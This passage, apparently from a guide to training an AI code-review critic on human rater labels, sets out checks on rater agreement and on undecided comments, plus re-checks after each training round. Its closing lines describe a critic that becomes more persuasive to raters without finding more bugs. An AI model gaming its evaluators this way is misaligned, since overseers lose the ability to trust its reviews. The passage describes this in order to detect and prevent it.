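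- **Second judges often disagree.** If they confirm fewer than half of the outside raters' rejections, a single rejection shouldn't count as a label. If they overturn more than a quarter of the authors' verdicts, the authors' labels need rechecking too, especially as the test comments don't measure how accurate the authors are.
- **Too many comments remain undecided.** If raters answer "cannot tell" more than 20% of the time, the developer should use their reasons to decide whether they need more time, more access or a decision about the code's purpose.

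The developer should repeat these checks after each round of training, because training changes the critic. Each time, the developer should collect new false alarms from the updated critic, have someone who knows the code confirm that they are false, and mix them into the raters' next batch. The original 200 test comments have to stay out of the training data. If raters accept more of the critic's comments, but the critic finds no more planted bugs and raises just as many false alarms on clean code, it has probably become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The developer should then stop training on the labels and go back to the previous version.
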